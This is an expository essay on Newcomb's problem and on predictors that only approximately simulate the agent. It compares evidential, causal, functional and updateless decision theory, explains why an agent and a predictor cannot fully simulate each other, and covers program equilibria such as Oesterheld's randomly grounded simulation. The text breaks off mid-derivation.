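# Decision theory with predictors that only approximately simulate the agent

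## Newcomb's problem and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person or a program, should choose given what it believes and wants. In most textbook problems the agent bets on things like rain or dice, which do not depend on anyone's guess about the bet. In Newcomb's problem, the agent faces a predictor, another person or program that has already forecast the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers still argue about it, mostly because two respectable ways of reasoning give opposite answers.

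### The boxes and the predictor

In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, the predictor examines the agent and forecasts its choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise. The agent, who knows all of this except the forecast, then thinks it over and chooses.

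| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The order of events matters in Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) specifies that nobody can alter the contents once the predictor has filled the boxes, that the agent then has ample time to deliberate, and that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. If the agent deliberated before the boxes were filled, its deliberation could influence the prediction in the ordinary causal way, and there would be much less to disagree about.

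In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) gave no number for the predictor's accuracy and only asked the reader to have "enormous confidence" in the predictions. Later writers gave a percentage, which is 90 in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) and 99 in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The accuracy, p, is the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given the choice made. For simplicity, we assume that p is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

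The argument for one-boxing is that people who do it nearly always get $1 million, while people who take both boxes nearly always get $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table the bottom row is better by $1,000. Decision theorists call this dominance. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to solve the problem. Of those readers, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and most of the others thought there was something wrong with the set-up.

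Many of the one-boxers objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the agent's act is not evidence about which state the world is in. Nozick had formulated this objection himself but dropped it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. The gene also makes its carriers more inclined towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the grounds that choosing scholarship would be evidence that S was his father, and it is hard to disagree, since the choice has no effect on who his father was.

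The main decision theories disagree about whether the forecast in Newcomb's problem is like the man's parentage or depends on the choice in some way that parentage doesn't.

### Three theories in one notation

All three theories below tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Write a for an act, o for a possible outcome and U(o) for how much the agent values that outcome (here, simply the dollars). To score an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The theories disagree about which probability to use. Following the presentation in Yudkowsky and Soares, and leaving out observations, since the agent in the standard problem sees nothing informative before choosing:

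Evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Functional decision theory (FDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

In EDT's formula, P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome o, given that the agent did a. The "do" in the other two formulas comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evaluating do(a) means setting the act to a, recomputing everything that the act causes, and leaving everything else as it was. In FDT's formula, F stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function. Evaluating do(F = a) means setting that output to a and recomputing everything that depends on it, wherever the procedure is run.

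Take EDT first. An agent who one-boxes finds the million with probability p. An agent who two-boxes finds it only if the predictor got it wrong, with probability 1 − p, and collects the extra $1,000 for certain. The expected utilities are

one-boxing: p × 1,000,000

two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, but accuracy barely above chance is enough to favor one-boxing. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, Neal notes, the accuracy has to exceed 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic cases, thinks Nozick was wrong about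 what people would do. Anyone who accepts EDT's formula has to one-box at that accuracy.

This calculation rests on two unstated assumptions. The agent must not already be certain of its choice, because one cannot condition on an event of probability zero. And p must be the agent's own probability that the prediction is correct, given everything the agent knows, which may differ from the predictor's accuracy over the whole population. Neal makes this second assumption a formal condition on a genuine Newcomb problem. The condition is easy to stipulate but much harder to satisfy once someone describes how the predictor works.

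CDT needs no accuracy threshold, because the choice has no causal effect on the contents of the opaque box. The probability q that the box is full is therefore the same under do(one-box) and do(two-box).

one-boxing: q × 1,000,000

two-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, and the accuracy p plays no part in the calculation. Even if a CDT agent is quite sure that a good predictor foresaw this reasoning and left the box empty, so that q is close to zero, two-boxing is still better by $1,000. Yet before the predictor examines the agent, the same agent would gladly bind itself to one-box if it could, because doing so at that point would cause the box to be full. One-boxers take this as a sign that something is wrong with CDT. Some causal decision theorists accept this result and say that the problem rewards irrational people.

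FDT also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. If the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent's own decision procedure on a description of the boxes, the procedure runs twice, once in the predictor and once in the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one of them correctly showing a different sum while the other stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds between two processes when the same computation determines the outputs of both. When an FDT agent supposes that its procedure outputs two-boxing, it therefore has to suppose that the predictor forecast two-boxing as well. If the predictor's copy is perfect, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the expected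 payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000.

These are EDT's numbers too, so Newcomb's problem alone does not separate EDT from FDT. Cases like the man and his two possible fathers do, at least on the simple reading of EDT. Whether S was the father does not depend on the output of anybody's decision procedure, so FDT sides with CDT there and tells the man to do what he likes, while EDT's formula seems to send him off to play baseball. (Defenders of EDT reply that a man who already notices his own scholarly leanings learns nothing further from his choice.)

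FDT, however, raises the harder question of what would follow from a logical impossibility. A fixed function on a fixed input has just one output, so for at least one of the two acts, do(F = a) describes an output the function cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for answering this question. Their formula takes a map of the dependencies as given, and they call drawing such maps perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The map is obvious when the predictor uses a perfect copy of the agent but much less so when it uses a rough model, a difficulty that critics have strongly emphasized.

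### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A fourth theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), changes what the agent chooses and when it evaluates the choice. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the idea. In its later form the agent chooses a policy: a rule that says what to do for every observation or computed result it might meet, possibly at random. It scores policies by the beliefs it had before any observations came in. With π for a policy, the formula is

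UDT: EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

where P is that earlier probability. The agent finds the best policy once and then, as McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes it, looks up what the policy says for the input it actually received.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy is just an act and UDT one-boxes for much the same reason as EDT. The two theories disagree when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the second box if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only that one. An EDT agent that sees the million conditions on that observation, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes, as does a CDT agent. A UDT agent compares policies instead. If the predictor is 99% accurate, "one-box if the second box is full, take both if it is empty" has an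 expected value of $990,010 before the agent sees the boxes, while "always take both" has an expected value of $11,000. The UDT agent therefore forgoes the $1,000 even when it can see the million, as does an FDT agent.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent that picks the best response to each observation separately can do worse than one that chooses a whole policy. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that optimises each choice separately can end up with $10 if it expects its other self to choose $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands, because that policy pays the most.

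### Programs, source code and running time

Phrases like "runs the agent's procedure" are easiest to make exact when the agent is a computer program, and much of the work on approximate predictors assumes that it is. A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out one step at a time. It takes an input, such as a description of two boxes, and if it finishes, it gives an output, such as "one-box". The program's source code is the text of its instructions, so another program can take that text as input.

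A predictor that has the agent's code can simulate it in full, which means running the whole decision procedure, step by step, on the inputs the agent will face. If the program uses no randomness, the same input always gives the same output, so a full simulation without errors predicts perfectly. The predictor can also reason about the code without running it. For example, if every instruction that ends the program also prints "one-box", the predictor can tell that the program will never print "two-box", however long and tangled the rest of the code is.

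A program's running time is the number of steps it takes before it stops, and some programs never stop. Simulating a program step by step generally takes at least as many steps as running it, and usually somewhat more. A predictor limited to a million steps therefore cannot fully simulate an agent that runs for a billion. It has to use an approximate simulation, meaning any substitute that takes fewer steps, such as cutting the run short or consulting a rough model of the agent. If the agent's procedure includes a simulation of the predictor, and the predictor's includes a simulation of the agent, neither run ever finishes.

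Wei Dai describes decisions in these terms. The agent is source code S, which receives an input X and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S in one or more places, and the agent considers how that program would run for each Y it might return. One of his examples contains a predictor, a function named Omega_Predict that takes S as an input. He omits the function's code, which the agent has to examine to estimate how accurate the predictor is.

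### What the problem leaves out

That omission is typical. Nozick wrote that "one might tell a longer story" about the being's powers, and in Gardner's column he suggested that the being might be a graduate student from another planet, or God. Yudkowsky and Soares let the predictor use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and then mostly work with its accuracy. The omission would be harmless if only accuracy mattered.

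Neal takes from an earlier paper the example of a game show whose predictor is right 99% of the time. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, and even EDT recommends taking the $1,000. FDT faces a different difficulty, because the predictor has only looked up a group the student belongs to and has run nothing resembling her decision procedure. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating the contestant's thoughts, and that CDT would then recommend one-boxing because the contestant could not tell whether she was the real one or the simulated one.

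EDT's advice can therefore change while the predictor's accuracy stays at 99%, and CDT's supposedly unconditional two-boxing may turn out to depend on how the predictor works. We therefore have to specify the predictor's method, which for most agents will have to use less computation than a perfect copy. Which shortcuts can a predictor use, or an agent trying to simulate the predictor in return? How much computation does each shortcut require, and do EDT, FDT and CDT still give the same advice when the simulation is partial, uses little computation or is sometimes wrong?

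## Why agent and predictor cannot both fully simulate each other

An agent that has the predictor's code has a reason to simulate the predictor, since the forecast determines what is in the opaque box. But if the predictor also tries to simulate the agent, neither gets an answer.

### Two programs that call each other

Suppose that each program has the other's source code and begins with a full simulation:

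```
AGENT(boxes):
    forecast = PREDICTOR(AGENT, boxes)
    return CHOOSE(forecast)

PREDICTOR(program, boxes):
    choice = program(boxes)
    return choice
```

CHOOSE is whatever rule the agent uses to turn a forecast into a choice. Starting the predictor sets off this chain of calls:

```
PREDICTOR(AGENT, boxes)
    runs AGENT(boxes)
        runs PREDICTOR(AGENT, boxes)
            runs AGENT(boxes)
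                ...
```

Each call waits for the one below it, and there is no last call, so neither program ever reaches its "return" line. On a physical computer, the run would end with an error when memory ran out. Starting with the agent instead gives the same chain without its first line.

The chain of simulations never ends, whatever CHOOSE does. Suppose CHOOSE ignores the forecast and always outputs "one-box". Anyone who reads the two programs can see that "one-box" is the correct forecast, but the programs still run forever because the agent computes the forecast before ignoring it. If CHOOSE copies the forecast, either "one-box" or "two-box" would be correct, and if it does the opposite, neither would. The endless run therefore doesn't show whether a correct forecast exists. Where one does, a predictor might still find it by reasoning about the code, or by stopping the simulation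 at random and using a default answer, but an agent that does the opposite of the forecast is a harder problem.

### An agent that does the opposite

Take any predictor that is a program without randomness and that always stops with a forecast. It doesn't have to simulate anything. It could study the agent's code, apply a statistical model or cast a horoscope. Now build this agent:

```
CONTRARY(boxes):
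    forecast = PREDICTOR(CONTRARY, boxes)
    if forecast is "one-box": return "two-box"
    otherwise: return "one-box"
```

Since the predictor always stops, CONTRARY always stops too, and its choice differs from the forecast by construction. The predictor is therefore wrong about CONTRARY, so no program of this kind is right about every agent. This proof is a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one in the 1930s to prove that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

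The argument assumes that CONTRARY has the predictor's code and enough time to run it before choosing. It also fails against a predictor that tosses a coin CONTRARY can't see, because running the code doesn't reveal how the coin landed. However, that predictor is right only half the time.

CONTRARY is also a poor strategy for making money. If the forecast is two-boxing, the agent takes only the opaque box, which is empty. But the diagonal argument only requires that such an agent could exist, and one is easy to write.

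### Counting the steps

CONTRARY runs the predictor and then does a little more, so it always needs more steps than the predictor does. Let A be the number of steps the agent takes and P the number the predictor takes. Simulating one step of another program takes at least one step. If the agent finishes by simulating the whole of the predictor's run and then choosing, we have

A ≥ P + 1

If the predictor finishes by simulating the whole of the agent's run and then reporting the result, we have

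P ≥ A + 1

Together these give A ≥ A + 2, which no finite number satisfies. Realistic simulators make the contradiction worse. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, each side needs more than ten times as many steps as the other. Faster computers don't help, because they shorten each step without reducing the number of steps needed.

One side can still fully simulate the other if the other stops trying to do the same. Suppose the agent tries to simulate the predictor, stops after a million steps if it has no answer, and then one-boxes. A predictor that can run for a hundred million steps can simulate the agent's whole computation, including the failed attempt to simulate the predictor, and forecast one-boxing. If the step limits are reversed, the agent may be able to work out the forecast instead, which raises other problems.

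A theorem in David Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) looks like a counterexample. Wolpert proves that a computer could in principle simulate the entire universe that contains it, including itself. He assumes that the universe develops by a deterministic rule that a program can compute, and that it contains a computer able to run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem. Roughly, for any program with a blank where its own code should go, there is a finished program that behaves as if the blank contained its own code. CONTRARY can use the same theorem to hand its own code to the predictor. For any time t, Wolpert obtains a program that takes in the state of everything outside the computer, runs for a finite time and outputs the state of the whole universe at t.

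Wolpert considers the objection that a computer simulating itself would have to simulate a computer simulating a computer, and so on without end. He avoids this regress by having the simulation finish after the moment it simulates. For example, a program simulating its own thousandth step finishes some time after that step, and its output includes what it was doing then, partway through the calculation. A program can therefore simulate itself as long as the answer can come late. But Wolpert's theorem doesn't provide the answer early enough for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor needs it before filling the boxes and the agent needs it before choosing.

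### Scriven and the question of who finishes

Long before most of this literature, the philosopher Michael Scriven used a human version of CONTRARY to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle (*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, 1965). He calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst alternatives. He thought this was common in cards, business, love and war.

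A contrapredictive person could choose at random among n alternatives, which would give the predictor a 1/n chance of being right. But if she can work out the prediction, she can choose something else and make the predictor wrong every time.

Scriven's proof assumes a rational, contrapredictive chooser, meaning one who wants to act contrary to predictions of her choice. She knows what information the predictor has about her and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose. If the information implies that she will pick a particular alternative, she picks a different one, so the information implied something false. If all of the information is true, it therefore can't imply which alternative she will pick. Scriven concluded that determinism doesn't guarantee predictability, and that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists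 do. He also pointed out that the contrapredictive motive is easy to program, so the same goes for computers.

He admitted that a third person watching the predictor and the chooser may be able to predict both of them, as long as the chooser isn't trying to foil the third person too. In general, someone with n alternatives can foil at most n − 1 predictors. The chooser in Newcomb's problem has two alternatives and so can foil only one, because if two predictors make opposite forecasts, one of them must be right.

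In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" (*Philosophical Studies* 17, no. 5, 1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof. They point out that the predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor was as good as any predictor could be, and didn't just run out of time. Scriven therefore needs the predictor to be able to do enough calculation to finish, and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, to be able to do enough to duplicate the predictor's work. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that some pair of amounts would be enough for both the "Compatibility Premise", and they see no reason to accept it.

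Two programs that rely on full simulation cannot both finish simulating each other, as the inequalities for A and P show. If the predictor finishes, the avoider doesn't, so the avoider never learns the prediction and the prediction is correct. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson compare this situation to two countries that each need more weapons than the other to feel safe.

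Lewis and Richardson also explain why the premise is easy to miss. For any given avoider, some possible predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and for any given predictor, some possible avoider can. Both claims are true, but summarizing them as "both can do enough" wrongly suggests that each could do enough against the other. They accept that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict, which CONTRARY also demonstrates. It doesn't follow that there is a single avoider no predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted.

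Lewis and Richardson argue that if the avoider had no limit on its calculation, the predictor could have no limit either. They add that neither would then ever stop, and they deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They also answer the common suggestion that the predictor should work out its prediction and then reverse it. However many times the predictor reverses its prediction, it has to settle on a final one, which the avoider duplicates and then violates.

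Lewis and Richardson seem clearly right about this, but their reply doesn't settle which side has more computation available, and neither does the usual version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor has to finish first, but the agent then gets ample time to think, so the predictor needs enough computation to simulate thinking the agent hasn't done yet.

### What the time hierarchy theorem rules out

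An agent can be slow to predict even if it never tries to simulate the predictor. The relevant result is the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Let n be the length of the input and T(n) a limit on the number of steps, where T is any reasonably well-behaved function. In one version of the theorem, some yes-or-no questions can be answered correctly on every input by a program that takes roughly T(n)² steps, but not by any program that takes at most T(n) steps.

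*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) uses an example in which 2²ⁿ steps are enough but 2ⁿ are not. For an input of 20 symbols (n = 20), that is about a trillion steps versus a million, although the theorem describes how running times grow and guarantees nothing for any single input length.

Suppose an agent's decision procedure is a program that answers one of these hard questions, with "yes" meaning one-boxing. A predictor limited to T(n) steps can't forecast this agent correctly on every input, because its forecasts would then answer the question within T(n) steps, which is impossible. So for some decision procedures, no method of prediction is both correct on every input and much faster than running the procedure.

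*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd 2013) applies the same reasoning to decisions in general. It describes a table with a row for every "decider", meaning any system that makes yes-or-no decisions and that a computer could simulate, and a column for every question. Each entry is the answer the decider gives within T steps, with silence counting as "no". Suppose one general method could compute any entry within T steps. We could then use it to build a new decider, g, which is in effect CONTRARY with a time limit. It answers each question k with the opposite of decider k's answer. Because g would be about as fast as the general method, it would have its own row in the table. But its answer to the question with the same number as its row would then have to be the opposite of itself, so no such method exists.

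Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel that they have free will, since deciders can't in general know what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding. He proves that any *general* method for predicting decisions must *sometimes* take longer than the decider takes. Elsewhere in the article he makes the stronger claim that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computational effort as we put into making them. The proof doesn't establish this, because a method could be much faster than the decider on nearly every question and slow or wrong on a few without contradicting the theorem.

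Something similar holds when there is no time limit. By a version of Turing's argument, no program can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision and what that decision will be. Any program that tries must fail some fraction of the time, but Lloyd notes that the failure rate can keep falling as programs improve. This is a fairly mild restriction for a predictor that only has to be right 99% of the time.

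There may also be shortcuts for predicting particular agents. Lloyd's simplest decider, a thermostat, has two internal states, and anyone can predict it. A long calculation can be just as predictable when it makes no difference to the result. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) describes a program that takes an input of n symbols, computes the 2ⁿ-th prime number, and then stops without printing anything. A simulator that recognises this program can skip the calculation and report at once that it prints nothing.

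For a fixed situation, an even simpler short cut is to store the answer. A deterministic program given one particular description of the boxes has only one possible output, assuming it stops. Either a one-line program that prints "one-box" or one that prints "two-box" will therefore predict the agent perfectly and almost instantly. Finding out which one may take a full simulation, but the predictor could have run that simulation earlier, or watched the agent play the same game before. The time hierarchy theorem can't show that a particular agent facing a particular pair of boxes is slow to predict, because the theorem applies only to methods that have to work for inputs of every length.

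### Does a correct prediction have to contain a copy?

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller are more interested in what a prediction has to contain than in how long it takes. In their example, a cook called John remembers his late Canadian wife on some mornings and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, someone scans John and his apartment in perfect detail and locks the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which works out what he will have for breakfast, though it may not finish until after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller ask whether the computer's calculation must include something that corresponds to John's memory of his wife.

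Krumm and Müller argue that if any computer that successfully predicts John's choice has to reproduce the relevant parts of John, we can regard him as the source of that choice, even in a deterministic world. They call this property "computational sourcehood". It also matters to FDT, since a predictor that had to reproduce the agent's reasoning would be running something close to the agent's own decision procedure.

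Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of programs has this property, but they haven't proved it. In support, they observe that a standard textbook universal machine, meaning a program that can run any other program, simulates the other program step by step. An observer can easily read the simulated program's state from the universal machine's memory.

It is difficult to define "easily read off" for every possible simulator. If we allowed any computable method of reading, a clock that only counts steps would qualify as a simulation of John, because the method could take the number on the clock, simulate John for that many steps itself and report the result. Krumm and Müller prove that this trick still works when the method's running time can grow only in proportion to the amount of data it reads.

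Krumm and Müller also consider allowing only very simple methods of reading. They describe a simulator that goes through every step of the other program but keeps nearly all of that program's working memory encrypted, decrypting only the part it needs at the moment. Under this strict definition, the simulator wouldn't count as containing a copy, even though it simulates every step. (They present this second argument as informal, and it depends on three stated assumptions.) They suggest that a good definition should require the reading to preserve structure, so that similar states of the simulated program correspond to similar states of the simulator. Nobody has yet proved that an accurate predictor must contain a copy of what it predicts.

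The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further and calls the problem of predicting someone's choice in Newcomb's problem "you-complete", meaning that it is as hard as copying the whole person. The name plays on "NP-complete", a term for problems that are provably as hard as any in a certain large class. The idea has some appeal because people can base a choice on anything they like, such as the number of letters in a neighbor's name, so a predictor can't safely leave out any part of a person. If Aaronson is right, the person choosing might even be the predictor's copy, which would matter a great deal for CDT.

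But "you-complete" is a conjecture, since nobody has proved anything about it comparable to the theorems about NP-complete problems. A choice *could* depend on any detail of a person, but it doesn't have to, and a predictor that is allowed some errors can ignore details that rarely matter. It is also unclear whether anyone could make the copy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether quantum mechanics puts interesting limits on how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain. He considers this a big unsolved scientific question and thinks known physics is consistent with either answer. If nobody can copy a brain accurately, people might still be able to predict many of each other's choices, and copying would then be harder than predicting.

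Other people can already predict some of an agent's decisions. Lloyd recalls that he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

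## Stopping the recursion at random

Two programs that fully simulate each other never finish. If each program has some chance of giving a default answer instead of simulating further, the chain of simulations eventually ends, at a point nobody can know beforehand. The method comes from game theory, where two players each try to predict the other, so each is both an agent and a predictor.

### Games between programs

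In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can cooperate, which gives the other player 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 1 point. The table lists the first player's points and then the second player's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
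| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does. Two players who follow this dominance argument get 1 point each, although they could have had 3.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that avoids this outcome, though others had found the program as early as the 1980s. It cooperates if the opponent's code is an exact copy of its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3 points. Neither can gain by switching to another program, because the original would defect against it and leave it with at most 1 point. This makes the pair a Nash equilibrium, and Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium between programs a program equilibrium.

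He also proved a "folk theorem" that covers other games. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on that player. Roughly, programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently and that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. The programs compare texts, play their parts in that outcome if the texts match, and punish the player whose program differs if they don't.

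But two people who write their programs separately will hardly ever produce the same text, and an extra space is enough to make both programs defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls Tennenholtz's equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. Looser textual checks are easy to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner had contained the right words and defected anyway.

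It seems better to look at what the opponent does. A program could run the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copy the result. This works if only one player does it, but when both do, the programs call each other forever. (Another approach, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed, is to search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.)

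### Why a fixed depth limit unravels

The simplest way to end the chain is to count levels. Suppose each program receives a level number along with the opponent's code. At level 0 it cooperates without simulating anything, and at any higher level it runs the opponent one level down and copies the result. If the real game starts both programs at level 10, each chain reaches level 0 after ten simulations. The program at level 0 cooperates, every level above it copies that move, and both players get 3 points.

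But anyone who reads the code can see that level 10 never occurs inside a simulation. A player can therefore submit a program that defects at level 10 and behaves as before at every other level. The opponent simulates this program only at level 9, where it cooperates, so the opponent cooperates. The defector gets 4 points and the opponent gets nothing. If both players make this change, they are back to 1 point each.

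Giving one side a higher limit doesn't help. If the first program starts at level 11 and the second at level 10, the first can check what the second actually does, but the second can check the first only at level 9. The first player can then defect at level 11 undetected. The second player, foreseeing this, has no reason to cooperate either. Lewis and Richardson's comparison with two countries that each need more weapons than the other also applies here, since each program has to look further than the other.

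Starting at a random level helps, but only if there is no highest level. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider programs that generate their random numbers from a finite string of bits, which implies a maximum level. A program that detected it was at the maximum could defect, because nobody would be simulating it. Cooperation one level down would then be pointless, since only programs at the maximum could respond to it, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to 0, as it does to each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Cooper and colleagues hope that a long enough string would make this weakness very hard to exploit, since the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the maximum rises. That may be good enough in practice, but a method with no maximum avoids the problem.

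### A default answer with probability ε

Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma has no level numbers:

```
GROUNDED(opponent):
    with probability ε: return "cooperate"
    otherwise: return opponent(GROUNDED)
```

With a small positive probability ε, called the grounding probability, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own code and does whatever that program does.

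Suppose both players submit GROUNDED. The first player's program probably starts by simulating the second player's, which tosses its own coin and probably simulates the first player's, and so on. At every level, the program cooperates immediately with probability ε. When one does, each program above it copies that answer, so the original program cooperates too. The chain has no maximum length, but it ends with probability 1.

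To find the mean number of levels, M, count the original program as the first. There is always at least one level. With probability 1 − ε the program starts a simulation, which has the same prospects as the original, so

M = 1 + (1 − ε) × M

which gives M = 1/ε. (Leaving out the original, the mean number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε.) When ε is 0.01, the chain has 100 levels on average. About half of all runs end within 69 levels, but the probability of going deeper than 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

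The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises these potentially long running times. Filan also found it wasteful that two copies of GROUNDED call each other so many times for no benefit. Oesterheld agreed but suggested a shortcut. A program that recognises the situation can draw the number of levels directly from the right probability distribution and work out the answer without making the calls. Against an opponent it doesn't recognise, it still has to run the simulations, which matters more if each simulation uses up resources.

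An opponent can't profit from defecting against GROUNDED as long as ε isn't too large. Suppose the opponent's program defects with probability d. GROUNDED then defects with probability (1 − ε) × d and cooperates otherwise. The opponent earns 1 point when it defects and 3 points when GROUNDED cooperates, so its expected score is

d + 3 × (1 − (1 − ε) × d) = 3 − (2 − 3ε) × d

If ε is below 2/3, any defection lowers this score. When ε is 0.01, an opponent that always defects expects 1.03 points instead of 3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same 2/3 limit and lets the two players use different values of ε, as long as at least one is above zero. It also shows that GROUNDED and several proof-based programs cooperate with each other.

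The trick that defeated the depth limit fails here because the opponent receives the same input, GROUNDED's code, in the simulation and in the real game. The opponent can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game unless something else distinguishes the two, such as the time on the computer's clock.

Spaces and other details of a program's text no longer matter, and GROUNDED can play against programs that are very hard to analyse, such as large neural networks. But nobody has defined this kind of robustness precisely. Oesterheld told Filan that it is still an intuitive notion, and that a game theorist who saw the later work at a conference found the lack of a formal definition strange.

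GROUNDED also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 4 points instead of 3. Filan thought this was sad. Oesterheld replied that whether to defect depends on where the opponent came from. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But a clever player might sometimes submit an unconditional cooperator and sometimes a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. This is a good reply for a game between strategists, but it doesn't justify cooperating with the rock.

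### The link to tit for tat

GROUNDED closely resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a chain of simulations, the deepest level is like the first round, because the program there cooperates without having observed a move. Each higher level responds to the one below it, and the real choice is like the last round. If a repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, the players don't know whether the current round is the last, just as GROUNDED's opponent doesn't know whether it is in a simulation.

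Oesterheld uses this link to turn other strategies into programs. The default answer can be any opening move, and the program can respond to the simulated action in any way, instead of just copying it. He proves that such programs inherit properties of the original strategy. For example, a constant defector gains an advantage over tit for tat only in the first round, and over GROUNDED only when the coin flip makes GROUNDED cooperate without simulating. At ε = 0.01, GROUNDED's expected score is 0.99 points and the defector's is 1.03.

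The program can't imitate strategies with a longer memory, because it receives only one earlier action. Filan mentions a strategy that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. GROUNDED can't imitate this strategy because it has no record of its own last move.

### Two simulations at every level

Some tasks seem to need a second simulation. To find out whether an opponent would cooperate regardless of what the program does, the program would have to test how the opponent responds to both cooperation and defection. In a three-player game, a program may need to simulate both of the other players. Each of those simulations can start two more, so the simulations form a branching tree instead of a single chain.

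Suppose a program gives its default answer with probability ε and otherwise runs two simulations of programs like itself. Let h be the probability that the whole tree finishes. Either the program stops at once or both simulations have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε) × h²

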